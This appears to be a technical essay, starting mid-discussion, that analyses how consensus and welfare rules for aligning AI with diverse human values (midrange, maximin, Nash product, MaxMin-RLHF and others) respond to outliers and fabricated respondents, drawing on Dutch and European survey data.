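The judgements show a similar pattern. Each participant had a 1 for every pair of a value and an option where they considered the value relevant to the option, and a 0 otherwise. The mean for each pair is therefore the share of participants who made that link: 45.2% (about 359 people) linked leadership to the municipality taking the lead, and 0.4% (three people) linked it to becoming a major energy supplier. The midrange is 0.5 for all 30 links. The median is 0 for all of them, because none had majority support, so only the mean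 distinguishes between the links.

Lera-Leri and colleagues also found that moving from the median to the midrange, the egalitarian rule, cuts the largest disagreement over a value's position from 3 places to 2 and raises the average disagreement by only 8%, but the resulting ranking is a five-way tie. For the links between values and options, the largest disagreement falls from 1 to 0.5, but the average also rises to 0.5 because every participant ends up exactly that far from the consensus on every link. The researchers describe this as a sevenfold increase in the average, but the shares they print imply an average of about 0.09 under the median, which makes the increase a little over fivefold.

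### Religion in 34 countries

The second case uses the European Values Study, a large survey programme, and treats whole countries as the respondents. A country's report is the share of its people who say religion is important in their lives. A share above 0.5 counts as a preference for "religiosity" over "permissiveness". This measure is crude because a devout person can also be permissive. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, who introduced the example in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (2022), say they want to illustrate the method, not to describe European values realistically.

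The 2024 paper gives figures for 12 of the 34 countries. Ten lie between 0.22 (Czechia) and 0.40 (Spain), while Croatia is at 0.61 and Georgia at 0.94. The table below, calculated from the published figures, shows the effect of excluding Georgia.

| Countries | Median | Mean | Midrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 in the 2024 paper | 0.355 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| The same 12 without Georgia | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.415 |
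| All 34 | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| All 34 without Georgia | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.545 |

Georgia alone reverses the midrange result among the 12 countries. Ten of them clearly favour permissiveness, but with Georgia included the midrange favours religiosity. Without Georgia, the mean falls by about 0.05 and the median hardly changes.

Removing Georgia has less effect in the full data from the 2022 paper. Montenegro is at 0.87, so the midrange stays above 0.5 without Georgia, and it would fall below 0.5 only if the seven most religious countries were all removed. But a change in one country at the low end could still reverse the result. If Czechia's share were below 0.06 instead of 0.22, the midrange would fall below 0.5, while the mean would fall by less than 0.01.

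The full data have no unique median. Seventeen countries are below 0.5 and seventeen above, so any number from 0.48 to 0.51 minimises the total distance. Lera-Leri and colleagues report 0.504 and conclude that the consensus favours religiosity, but 0.49 would have minimised the distance equally well and supported the opposite conclusion. Removing Georgia breaks the tie and gives a median of 0.48. Of the three methods, only the mean would stay on the same side of 0.5 if any single country in the full data changed its value. Even if Georgia's value were 0, the mean would still be just above 0.5.

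The midrange looks safer in this case than it would be in a survey of individuals, because each country's report is already an average over many people and one careless or dishonest person can hardly change it. In the Dutch consultation, by contrast, each report came from one person.

### Weights that vanish

If a developer doubts a report and gives it less weight, the midrange does not change. As p grows, the largest distance outweighs any difference in weight, and Lera-Leri and colleagues point out that the weights disappear from the formula when p is infinite.

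Their European results show the weights fading. In one version of the calculation all 34 countries count equally, and in the other each counts in proportion to its population. These are the consensus preferences for religiosity:

| Distance exponent | Equal weights | Population weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 (mean) | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Infinity (midrange) | 0.580 | 0.580 |

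With the median, populous countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain bring the consensus down to 0.444. At infinity, the result depends only on Georgia and Czechia, which together have about 15 million of the 687 million people in the study.

Down-weighting a suspicious answer fails in the same way. Suppose that 100 people report 0, one reports 1, and the developer gives the outlier a hundredth of the normal weight, which has the same effect as raising the number of ordinary respondents to 10,000. The consensus falls from 0.091 to 0.0099 at p = 3, but stays at 0.5 at p = ∞. Only a weight of exactly zero changes the midrange, and that is the same as deleting the answer. Most data-quality checks give a degree of suspicion, not a certainty, but a developer who uses the midrange has to either delete the answer or leave its influence unchanged.

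This problem comes from one way of writing the formula. Salas-Molina and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2024 paper, raise the weight to the power p along with the distance. When p is infinite, their rule minimises the largest product of weight and distance. An outlier at 1 with a weight of 0.01 then moves the consensus to 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, instead of 0.5. This version suits a developer who wants both an egalitarian rule and weights that still have an effect, but an outlier with full weight has as much influence as before.

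Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how far the consensus for each exponent lies from the median and from the midrange, and then to choose an exponent knowing which it is closer to. The two distances are equal at an exponent near 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. The plot is useful, but anyone who sees the results before choosing an exponent can also choose the verdict. With population weights, the consensus narrowly favours permissiveness with an exponent of 2 and religiosity with an exponent of 3.

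### Only the most disputed item counts

The formula covers all items at once. This makes no difference for a finite exponent, because the sum separates into one sum for each item, but it makes a large difference at infinity, where only the largest disagreement on any item counts.

Suppose reports on one item run from 0 to 1, and reports on another run from 0.4 to 0.6. The consensus on the first item has to be 0.5, which leaves a largest disagreement of 0.5. Any consensus from 0.1 to 0.9 on the second item stays within that limit. The rule therefore allows a consensus of 0.9 on the second item, even though nobody reported more than 0.6.

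Lera-Leri and colleagues used European data to calculate how religious and non-religious people in each country judge divorce and parenthood by same-sex couples, on a scale from −1 to 1. The countries differ most over non-religious people's judgement of same-sex parenthood, which ranges from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland. This fixes the consensus on that question at about −0.08, the figure both papers report. Religious people's judgement of divorce ranges only from −0.50 in Georgia to 0.56 in Sweden, so any consensus on divorce between −0.215 and 0.275 is equally good under the formula, whether it is for or against divorce.

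This freedom probably explains why the consensus for non-religious people's judgement of divorce is 0.234 in the 2022 paper and 0.159 in the 2024 paper, since both values are optimal. If developers leave the choice to the software, the target on most questions may depend on which solver they use. They can avoid this by calculating the midrange separately for each item, which would give about 0.155 for the divorce item.

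### The case for moving towards the outlier

Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, recommend the rule for cases where a developer wants outliers to have more influence. Their example is participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. A proposal to replace stairs with ramps would transform the lives of a few residents but make no difference to most, so it may never win enough votes. A value system that over-represents those few would give it a better chance. Abia and colleagues accept that the result can differ from what the majority wants.

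The aim is reasonable, but the midrange is a poor way to achieve it. Suppose 97 residents rate the importance of ramps at 3 out of 10 and two wheelchair users rate it at 9. The midrange is 6, twice what most people said. Then one more resident, who resents the cost, answers 0. That answer lowers the midrange by 1.5 points, to 4.5, but lowers the mean by only 0.03. The midrange gives all the weight to the most extreme answer on each side, even though the people who gave those answers may not have the greatest need.

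If a small group only wants to undermine the process, Abia and colleagues suggest using p = 1, which gives the median, because the median is "basically unaffected by outliers". To follow this advice, an organiser has to know whether the outliers are wheelchair users or saboteurs before choosing the rule. An organiser who knew that could exclude the saboteurs. If both groups are present, no single exponent will favour one and ignore the other.

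Abia and colleagues suggest that a suitable exponent between these extremes might compensate for unequal turnout in participatory budgets, where people with high incomes tend to take part more than people with low incomes. But a higher exponent gives more influence to people with unusual answers, whatever their income, so it wouldn't help poorer residents if they mostly gave middling answers. Weighting each income group by its share of the population corrects the imbalance directly, as long as the exponent is low enough for the weights to take effect.

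Salas-Molina and colleagues offer a compromise that minimises several kinds of disagreement together. They first show that adding the formulas for p = 1 and p = infinity can fail. In a forest-planning case from Lycksele in Sweden, based on interviews with seven recreational users, the total was 184.17 for p = 1 and 4 for p = infinity. The larger number dominated, so the combined consensus was identical to the one for p = 1. They therefore divide each total by the smallest value it can take on its own.

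The balanced version is much more resistant to outliers than the midrange. When 99 people answer 2, 3 or 4 in equal numbers and one answers 10, the consensus stays at 3. If the 99 answers were spread evenly from 2 to 4, the outlier would raise the consensus to about 3.15, and it would stay above 3.1 however many more people answered. This small but lasting influence may be close to what defenders of egalitarian rules want.

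### Several agreements instead of one

All these rules produce one consensus for everybody. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) argue that a single consensus may represent nobody when people's values differ a lot, and that people should be able to reject an agreement. Their method lets groups form around separate agreements.

Each participant has a value system and a limit on how far an agreement may depart from it. The method links two participants if the distance between their value systems is within both of their limits. In every round, participants move towards the people they are linked to, while a second force pulls them back towards their original values. Links form and break as the distances change. In the end, each connected group shares one agreement, which maximises the total utility of its members. A participant's utility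 is minus the squared distance between the agreement and their own values, with a heavier penalty on the values they rank highly. Each group's agreement is therefore a weighted mean of its members' reported values.

The researchers applied the method to the same two surveys, using a version of the Dutch data with 876 participants. They calculated the distance between every pair of value systems and used the quartiles of those distances as everybody's limits on compromise. They didn't ask participants how far they would compromise.

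| Limit on compromise | Groups in the Dutch data | Groups in the European data |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quartile of distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Highest quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not tested |

When European countries are split into two groups, most Western countries are in one, and most Eastern countries are in the other with Italy and Portugal. Georgia can then no longer pull Denmark towards religiosity.

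Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues compared participants' utilities under separate agreements with those under the method of Lera-Leri and colleagues. For the Dutch links between values and options, the midrange gave everybody a utility between −12.33 and −8. A range this narrow is expected when the consensus is about equally far from everybody. The median produced the widest range, with very low utilities for some participants. Separate agreements gave most participants higher utilities than the midrange did, and more participants had high utilities as the limits became tighter. For the priorities among values, the two tighter limits also left fewer people with low utilities than the other methods did.

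Part of this improvement was inevitable, because smaller groups can always fit their members more closely. If every participant formed a group of one, all utilities would reach their maximum of zero. The measure also favours the group agreements because it uses squared distances, which they minimise by design and which neither the median nor the midrange aims to minimise. The comparison is good evidence that one consensus fits these populations badly, but it can't show how many agreements a developer should accept.

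Separate agreements contain outliers well. With the tightest limit, the Dutch data produced one large group and many small ones, often with a single member. An invented respondent with extreme answers would probably end up alone in a group, leaving everyone else's agreement unchanged. This works for a municipality that can adopt different policies in different districts, or for an assistant that each user can adjust. But if an AI system has to behave the same way towards everyone, someone has to combine the 45 agreements. Giving each agreement equal weight would raise the weight of a respondent alone in a group from 1/876 to 1/45.

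## Maximising the lowest reported utility

The maximin rule depends only on the lowest utility reported for each option, whereas the midrange also depends on the highest. One respondent who reports a very low utility for an option can therefore rule it out, even if everyone else likes it.

### One respondent against ninety-nine

Suppose 100 people rate three possible assistant behaviours from 0 to 1. Ninety-nine agree, and one is an outlier.

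| Option | The 99 | The outlier | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.792 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.208 | 0.2 |

The mean rule picks A, while maximin picks C, the only option that nobody rates at 0. Compared with A, C gives each of the 99 0.6 less and the outlier 1 more. Maximin would still pick C if a million people shared the majority's view.

The outlier would have the same effect with less extreme ratings, such as 0.19 for A and B and 0.2 for C. C can also win when the others find it intolerable. If the outlier rates A and B at 0, C wins even if everyone else rates it at 0.01.

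A careless mistake can also change the result. If the hundredth person agrees with the others but reads the scale backwards, she reports 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest ratings are then 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C, so maximin picks B even though all 100 people prefer A.

If A and B really would ruin the outlier's life, maximin is meant to pick C. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a Rawlsian designer can't discard outliers as noise, because the designer judges the outcome by them. A developer who adopts maximin therefore gives up the usual statistical defence against bad data.

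### Complaints count and enthusiasm does not

An extra respondent can lower an option's lowest rating or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it, so they can promote an option only by rating its rivals low. If the outlier had rated A, B and C at 0.8, 0.5 and 1, maximin would have picked A. In the original example, the outlier could have rated C at 0.2 instead of 1 and the result would have been the same.

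Adding copies of an existing respondent doesn't change the result, because every option's lowest rating stays the same. A thousand people who share the outlier's view have the same power as one, and the 99 can't make A win again by recruiting more supporters. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017), which studies rules for dividing time or money between several outcomes, calls this property clone invariance. It finds the property acceptable when a club must give every member some important training, but not when residents vote on a budget. Clone invariance also means that an attacker needs only one fabricated respondent, so a check that catches 99 out of 100 duplicate accounts doesn't reduce the attacker's influence.

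This result is hard to avoid without giving up the moral idea behind it. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) shows that two beliefs together commit a person to maximin. One is that a tiny gain for well-off people, however many there are, can never justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off. The other is that copying the whole population should not change the ranking of options. Maximin then requires substantial sacrifices from any number of well-off people for a tiny gain to the worst off. A developer who wants the number of people affected to matter has to let enough small gains outweigh one large loss.

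### When the veto fails

C wins only because nobody rates it at 0. If one of the 99 did, all three options would tie and maximin would give no guidance. The same would happen if a second outlier reported 1 for A and 0 for B and C.

In a survey of thousands, almost every option will probably get the lowest rating from somebody, so ties may be more common than vetoes. In *Pessimistic Evaluation*, Diaz (2024) judged the search systems entered in a 2021 retrieval competition by their worst result on any query, and 83% of them tied. He explains that most systems score zero on at least one query, either because they fail in different ways or because they all fail on some unusual queries.

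Leximin can break such ties. If one of the 99 rates C at 0, the next-lowest ratings are 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C, so A wins under leximin. Diaz recommends leximin partly because it always ranks a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody as an improvement, whereas maximin can rank the two outcomes as equal. But leximin doesn't help in the original example, where C wins on the lowest rating without a tie.

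Two outliers who disagree can also defeat A under leximin. Suppose the second reports 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A now has two ratings of 0, while B and C have one each, so leximin picks B.

When many people rate options at 0, the bottom of the scale, leximin in effect picks the option with the fewest zeros. Suppose that 31 people out of 10,000 rate one option at 0 and everyone else rates it at 1, while 30 people rate another option at 0 and everyone else rates it at 0.1. Leximin picks the second option, but one more rating of 0 for that option would reverse the choice. Adding copies of a respondent can therefore change the result under leximin, although it has no effect under maximin.

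### If the policy can randomise

A language model's policy can give different responses to the same prompt, so a developer can apply maximin to mixtures of options. Suppose that the policy gives C with probability c and A the rest of the time. It has no reason to use B, which the outlier likes no more than A and everyone else likes less. The average utilities are:

each of the 99: 0.8 × (1 − c) + 0.2 × c = 0.8 − 0.6c

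the outlier: c

The lower of the two utilities is highest when they are equal, at c = 0.5. The 99 people's utility falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the outlier's rises from 0 to 0.5. This is better for the majority than getting C every time, but one person still determines half of the responses, however many people took part.

Randomising also removes the majority's protection. Even if the 99 all rate C at 0, the two utilities are equal when 0.8 × (1 − c) = c, so C is still chosen 44% of the time.

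Fabricated respondents also have more influence if they differ from each other. Suppose each of k outliers likes only one option, which everyone else rates at 0. Maximin gives each of these options a probability of 0.8 / (1 + 0.8k). With ten outliers, A has a probability of 11% and everyone's utility is 0.089.

### Between the mean and the minimum

The mean and the minimum belong to one family of rules, the power means:

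M = ((u₁^q + u₂^q + … + uₙ^q) / n)^(1/q)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the respondents' utilities for an option, and q is the *welfare exponent*. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. M approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the utilities) as q approaches 0, and the minimum as q approaches minus infinity. The table below shows how much one unhappy respondent affects M when everyone else has a utility of 1.

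| Welfare exponent q | One of 100 people at 0.01 | One of 1,000,000 people at 0.01 | One of 100 people at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.503 | 1.000 | 0 |
| −5 | 0.025 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

A single zero forces the result to zero for every exponent of 0 or below. At q = 0 the reason is that any product with a factor of 0 is 0. For a negative exponent, let r = −q and let u be the lowest utility. The sum inside the formula is at least u^(−r), and raising it to the negative power −1/r turns this lower limit into an upper limit:

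M ≤ n^(1/r) × u

As u falls to 0, so does M, however happy the others are. (A negative power of 0 is undefined, so the value at 0 is this limit.)

With a positive exponent, a zero adds nothing to the sum, and the other utilities still count. If all the others are 1, M is (1 − 1/n)^(1/q), which is above 0. But M can be low if q is close to 0. With 100 people, it is 0.90 at q = 0.1 and 0.37 at q = 0.01.

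The inequality also shows that adding respondents can dilute a low utility but not a zero. Under the harmonic mean, one respondent with a utility of 0.0001 limits the result to 0.01 in a survey of 100 people. In a survey of a million, the limit is 100, which has no effect on a scale that ends at 1.

Rigobon's formula moves from the mean to the minimum without giving zero this special power. It averages exponentials of people's losses:

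(1/λ) × log(average of exp(λ × loss))

The designer chooses the option with the lowest value. When λ is close to 0, the formula gives the average loss, and when λ is very large, it gives the largest loss. If a respondent's loss is 1 minus her utility, A beats C in the earlier example until λ reaches about 23. With a million people in the majority, A beats C until λ reaches about 69. A designer can therefore give unhappy people considerable priority without giving any of them a veto.

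Asking for rankings instead of ratings also weakens the veto. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) derives how many points each place in a ranking should earn to maximise the expected power mean, assuming a large electorate whose members draw their utilities independently from the same distribution. With three options and utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, first, second and third place earn 1, 0.5 and 0 points for the arithmetic mean; 1, 0.67 and 0 for the geometric mean; and 1, 1 and 0 for the minimum. Under the minimum's points, only a last place hurts an option, and the outlier can rank A or B last, but not both. If she ranks A last, B wins, because the other 99 all rank C last.

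### The Nash product

The *Nash product* multiplies everyone's utilities together. The option with the highest product also has the highest geometric mean, so maximising the product is the rule with q = 0. It is a popular compromise because it favours both high utilities and equal ones.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people prefer compromises that maximise the sum of utilities or their product, known as the Nash product. In one scenario, a proposal could reduce the cost of a medical visit by $51 for each of three equal groups, or by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others. The unequal proposal has the higher sum, 203 to 153, and the equal one has the higher product, 132,651 to 10,201. When the two rules disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the higher product. But the scenarios all had three groups of equal size, and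 the researchers kept every utility at 1 or above because the product breaks down at lower values. The study is good evidence that people like the Nash product as a compromise between large groups, but it didn't test what they think when one person in a hundred reports a zero.

In the example with options A, B and C, the outlier's zeros make the products for A and B zero, so C wins, as it does under maximin. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) avoid both the Nash product and maximin in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*. They design systems for distributing aid under differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's data should barely change the results for others. One person with a welfare of 0 forces both the Nash product and the minimum to 0, so they maximise the sum instead.

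The usual fix is to replace very low utilities with a small positive floor, as Diaz does when he uses the geometric mean. With a floor of 0.01, A's geometric mean is 0.77 and C's is 0.20, so A wins. A would win with any floor above 10^−59. But the size of the floor matters in a small panel. If only two people oppose the outlier, A needs a floor above 0.0625 to win, so with a floor of 0.01 the outlier would still decide the result.

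Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a much larger adjustment, adding 0.5 to each utility in their main experiments. Their method decides which preference labels to collect from people and which to leave to an AI simulator. A person's utility is how accurately the labels represent her preferences, not how satisfied she is. With an exponent of −5, one of their settings, a small improvement for someone at 0 counts 729 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 1. Even with this very strong priority, six people would be enough to outweigh the outlier in the A, B and C example.

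Ding and colleagues also prove that, if only one choice maximises the lowest utility, a sufficiently negative exponent always selects it, whatever positive weights people have. If the developer keeps lowering the exponent, the adjustment therefore can't prevent a veto, and reducing a suspicious respondent's weight eventually has no effect, as with the midrange.

The Nash product gives much better results when the policy can randomise. In the A, B and C example, it maximises (0.8 − 0.6c)^99 × c, which puts c at about 0.013, so C appears in 1.3% of responses instead of half. If nine copies of the outlier join the survey, C's share rises to 12%, so the size of the outlier group affects the result again. Aziz and colleagues prove a general version for people who simply like or dislike each outcome. Under the Nash product, a group with identical preferences that makes up a tenth of the voters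 gets an outcome it likes at least a tenth of the time. This protects minorities in proportion to their size, but only where a system can vary its responses.

### A test with a language model

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) tried the mean, the Nash product and the minimum in a working system. Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted 16 possible consensus statements, and a reward model predicted how much each participant would agree with each one. The system used one of the three rules to combine these predictions into a score for each statement, and showed the group the highest-scoring one.

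The choice of rule made no reliable difference to the average or minimum agreement. In the only statistically significant comparison, the mean rule produced a higher minimum agreement than the rule designed to maximise it. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the mean rule was already choosing statements that raised the minimum. Prediction errors may also have contributed, since the minimum depends on a single predicted score.

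These results are weak evidence about large surveys, because one person in a group of five already has a fifth of the weight in a mean. The researchers had also removed questions that seemed likely to attract extremist views, so the experiment probably included few respondents like the outlier.

### Who counts as the worst off

Bakker and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that utilities are comparable between people. Economists have long disagreed about such comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes Kenneth Arrow's view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and describes Sen's reply that someone ranking options for a society may need comparable measures of welfare.

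As with Carla's harsh marking, maximin's choice can change when one respondent uses the scale differently. Suppose the hundredth respondent rates A, B and C at 0.3, 0.25 and 0.5. The lowest ratings from all respondents are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, so A wins. If she halves all her ratings without changing her views, hers become 0.15, 0.125 and 0.25. The lowest ratings are then 0.15, 0.125 and 0.2, so C wins.

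*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) shows the problem in a simulation of warehouse inspections. The simulated agents cared about different warehouses and received a penalty when something went wrong in one of theirs. The size of the penalties varied randomly between agents, so those with large penalties tended to look worse off. The paper scales each agent's result from 0 to 1 and measures inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means complete equality. With ten agents, the egalitarian rule, leximin, did not produce more equality than maximising the sum (0.21 for leximin, 0.20 for the sum). In a simpler test with five agents, leximin did produce more equality (0.29 against 0.44).

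An obvious remedy is to scale each respondent's utilities from 0 to 1 before applying maximin:

scaled utility = (utility − her lowest) / (her highest − her lowest)

In the A, B and C example, the 99 people's ratings become 1, 0.5 and 0, while the outlier's stay at 0, 0 and 1. Every option now has a lowest rating of 0, and leximin selects A. But if the policy can randomise, maximin still selects C half the time.

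The veto returns in full if the list includes an option everyone rejects. Suppose option D is a page of gibberish, which all 100 people rate at 0. The majority's scaled ratings for A, B, C and D are 1, 0.625, 0.25 and 0, and the outlier's are 0, 0, 1 and 0. Maximin picks C again. If the policy can randomise, C's share rises from 50% to 57%, even though the policy never picks D.

Scaling can even give a veto to a respondent who hardly cares which option wins. Suppose the hundredth respondent rates C at 0.61 and the other three options at 0.60. Without scaling, maximin picks A. Scaling changes her ratings to 1 for C and 0 for the other options, the same as the outlier's, so C wins.

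Alamdari and colleagues prefer methods that use only how people rank the possible policies. Their max-quantile rule looks for a mixture that comes as high as possible in everybody's ranking of all the mixtures. It reduced the Gini index to 0.06 with ten agents and is unaffected by how people use a scale, but it still gives the outlier great power. In the A, B and C example, if a mixture of A and C uses C a fraction c of the time, the outlier prefers it to a share 1 − (1 − c)² of all mixtures, and everyone else prefers it to a share 1 − 2c². These shares are equal when C appears 41% of the time.

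The *proportional veto core*, which they also adapt to AI policies, limits how much respondents can veto. Roughly, it lets any x% of respondents block x% of the possible policies. One person in a hundred can block only the 1% of mixtures she likes least, those that give C less than about 0.5% of the time. The other 99 can block any mixture of A and C that gives C more than about 7% of the time.

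## Protecting the worst-off group instead of the worst-off person

A developer who wants to protect the worst off without giving every respondent a veto can compare groups instead of individuals. *Group maximin* averages the utilities within each group and chooses the option whose lowest group average is highest. This is closer to Rawls's difference principle than comparing individuals is. How well group maximin resists outliers depends on the size of the smallest group and on who defines the groups.

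### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Chakraborty and colleagues published the best-known version for language models, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among the methods that make the aggregation rule more explicit, but cautions that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

The method needs to know who made each comparison, but not which group they belong to. The developer chooses a number of clusters, gives each one its own reward model, and repeats two steps until the clusters stop changing:

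1. Put each person in the cluster whose reward model best predicts her choices. The algorithm multiplies together the probabilities that a model gave to each of her choices, and the highest product wins.
2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons made by the people now in its cluster.

Suppose one model gave each of a person's ten choices a probability of 80%, and another gave each 60%. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.107 for the first model and 0.006 for the second, so she joins the first model's cluster.

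The developer then trains the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible:

lowest group's average of r − (1/β) × KL(new policy, starting model)

In each round, the algorithm scores the policy's responses with every reward model and finds the group with the lowest average. It then adjusts the policy to raise that group's score, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. When another group has the lowest average, the algorithm switches to raising that group's score.

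In the small experiment with film reviews, this produced reviews that were both positive and short, as the two groups wanted. The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a small model by current standards. GPT-4 played the annotators and also judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's. The table gives these win rates as percentages for three datasets, each with two groups. The ratios are the number of majority users per minority user when the researchers trained on a single reward model.

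| Dataset and group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, majority | 57.50 | 56.00 | 55.11 |
| P1, minority | 60.00 | 51.97 | 45.08 |
| P2, majority | 54.50 | 53.73 | 53.96 |
| P2, minority | 56.00 | 54.00 | 45.98 |
| P3, majority | 57.78 | 55.85 | 56.00 |
| P3, minority | 55.56 | 52.62 | 45.00 |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the 10:1 model by at least ten points for every minority, without doing worse for the majority. But the researchers describe the users in their clustering experiment as split evenly between the two groups, so the 1:1 model looks like the fairer comparison. The minority gains eight points over that model on one dataset and two or three on the others. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about seven points.

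The clustering placed every user correctly after four iterations. This was an easy test, because the simulated users answered honestly and came from two sharply different groups, and the researchers had told the algorithm to look for two clusters.

### When the worst-off group is also small

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) tested how MaxMin-RLHF performs as the minority shrinks. They repeated the film-review experiment and found that the minority's results came close to the majority's only once the minority made up about 20% of the data. Below that, the responses suited the minority less and less as its share fell, although the method is supposed to put the worst-off group first.

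The problem is that small groups supply little data. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and the bound on its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If everyone in groups of 900, 90 and 10 people makes the same number of comparisons, the bound is about 9.5 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. The developer may be training the policy for a group whose preferences the reward model misrepresents.

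Finding the worst-off group is also hard when two groups are about equally badly off. In the analysis by Mukherjee and colleagues, the amount of data that is enough to guarantee a correct choice grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap between the groups, so halving the gap multiplies that amount by about sixteen.

Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, learns a set of shared traits from everybody's comparisons and describes each group's reward as a weighted mix of them. They compared the two methods on film reviews and on school mathematics problems. In the mathematics test, the majority mainly wanted brief answers, while the minority mainly wanted answers that teach by asking guiding questions. These are the minority's average scores:

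| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharing traits between groups helps most when the minority is small. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF does better than sharing once the minority reaches 15%, perhaps because the group then has enough data for its own model and no longer benefits from sharing the majority's traits. MaxMin-RLHF also scores higher with a 1% minority than with a 5% minority, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

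Sharing might also limit the influence of outliers, since a few odd answers in a small group can change its mix of traits but can't easily add a trait that nobody else has. A minority with a truly unusual need would find it just as hard to add one. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test dishonest or careless annotators.

### Two people in a group of ten

Averaging within a group dilutes an outlier only in proportion to the group's size. To shift a group's average by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, someone would have to replace 180 members of a group of 900, 18 of a group of 90, or two of a group of 10, if each replacement changed a score from one end of the scale to the other.

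Suppose these three groups rate option A at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and everyone rates option B at 0.5. Group maximin picks A. The last column below shows how many people would have to change their rating of A to 0 for B to win.

| Group size | Average for A | Average for B | Changed ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 338 |
| 90 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 |

Two people out of 1,000 can therefore reverse the choice if they belong to the smallest group. Their new ratings lower A's average across the whole population by only 0.0012, from 0.789. Forming groups has raised the number of people needed to reverse the choice from one, under individual maximin, to two. Adding a million people to the largest group would not raise it further.

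A minimum group size would make it harder for a few respondents to change the result. If the developer merges the group of 10 with the group of 90, their joint average for A is 0.69, and 28 ratings would have to change to 0 to bring it below 0.5. But the ten people would have only a tenth of the weight in the merged group, so even if A were intolerable to all of them, the joint average would still be 0.63.

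### Who draws the groups

If an algorithm forms the groups from people's answers, outliers can change who is in each group as well as the group averages. In *Some issues in robust clustering*, Hennig (2023) explains that when a standard method fits a fixed number of bell-shaped clusters, one sufficiently distant outlier ends up in a cluster of its own, which forces two genuine clusters to merge.

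The usual statistical remedies don't suit group maximin. *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures*, an earlier paper by Hennig, recommends letting the software choose the number of clusters, so that it can isolate extreme outliers in clusters of one and protect the estimates for the other clusters. But group maximin gives a cluster of one as much protection as a cluster of 900, so isolating an outlier restores its individual veto. The developer would have to exclude such clusters from the maximin step.

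Hennig knows of no formal definition that separates a group of outliers from a legitimate cluster, and says that even a cluster of one may be valid. Someone has to choose a minimum size using knowledge of the subject. The choice cuts both ways, because a method that can ignore any 5% of the data will also overlook a real minority of 4%. (Whether other evidence can tell the two apart is a separate question.)

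Comparisons between two responses are harder to exploit than scores with no limit, since no single choice can be arbitrarily far from the others. In MaxMin-RLHF, a handful of outliers would take over a cluster only if giving them their own reward model improved the predictions more than giving one to a real minority. However, the fitting step weights every comparison equally, so an annotator who makes 1,000 comparisons has as much influence on a reward model as 100 annotators who make ten each. A developer can prevent this by giving each person the same total weight.

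An outlier can also join an existing cluster. Someone who copies a small minority's choices on 19 of 20 comparisons will probably end up in that minority's cluster, whatever she answers on the last one.

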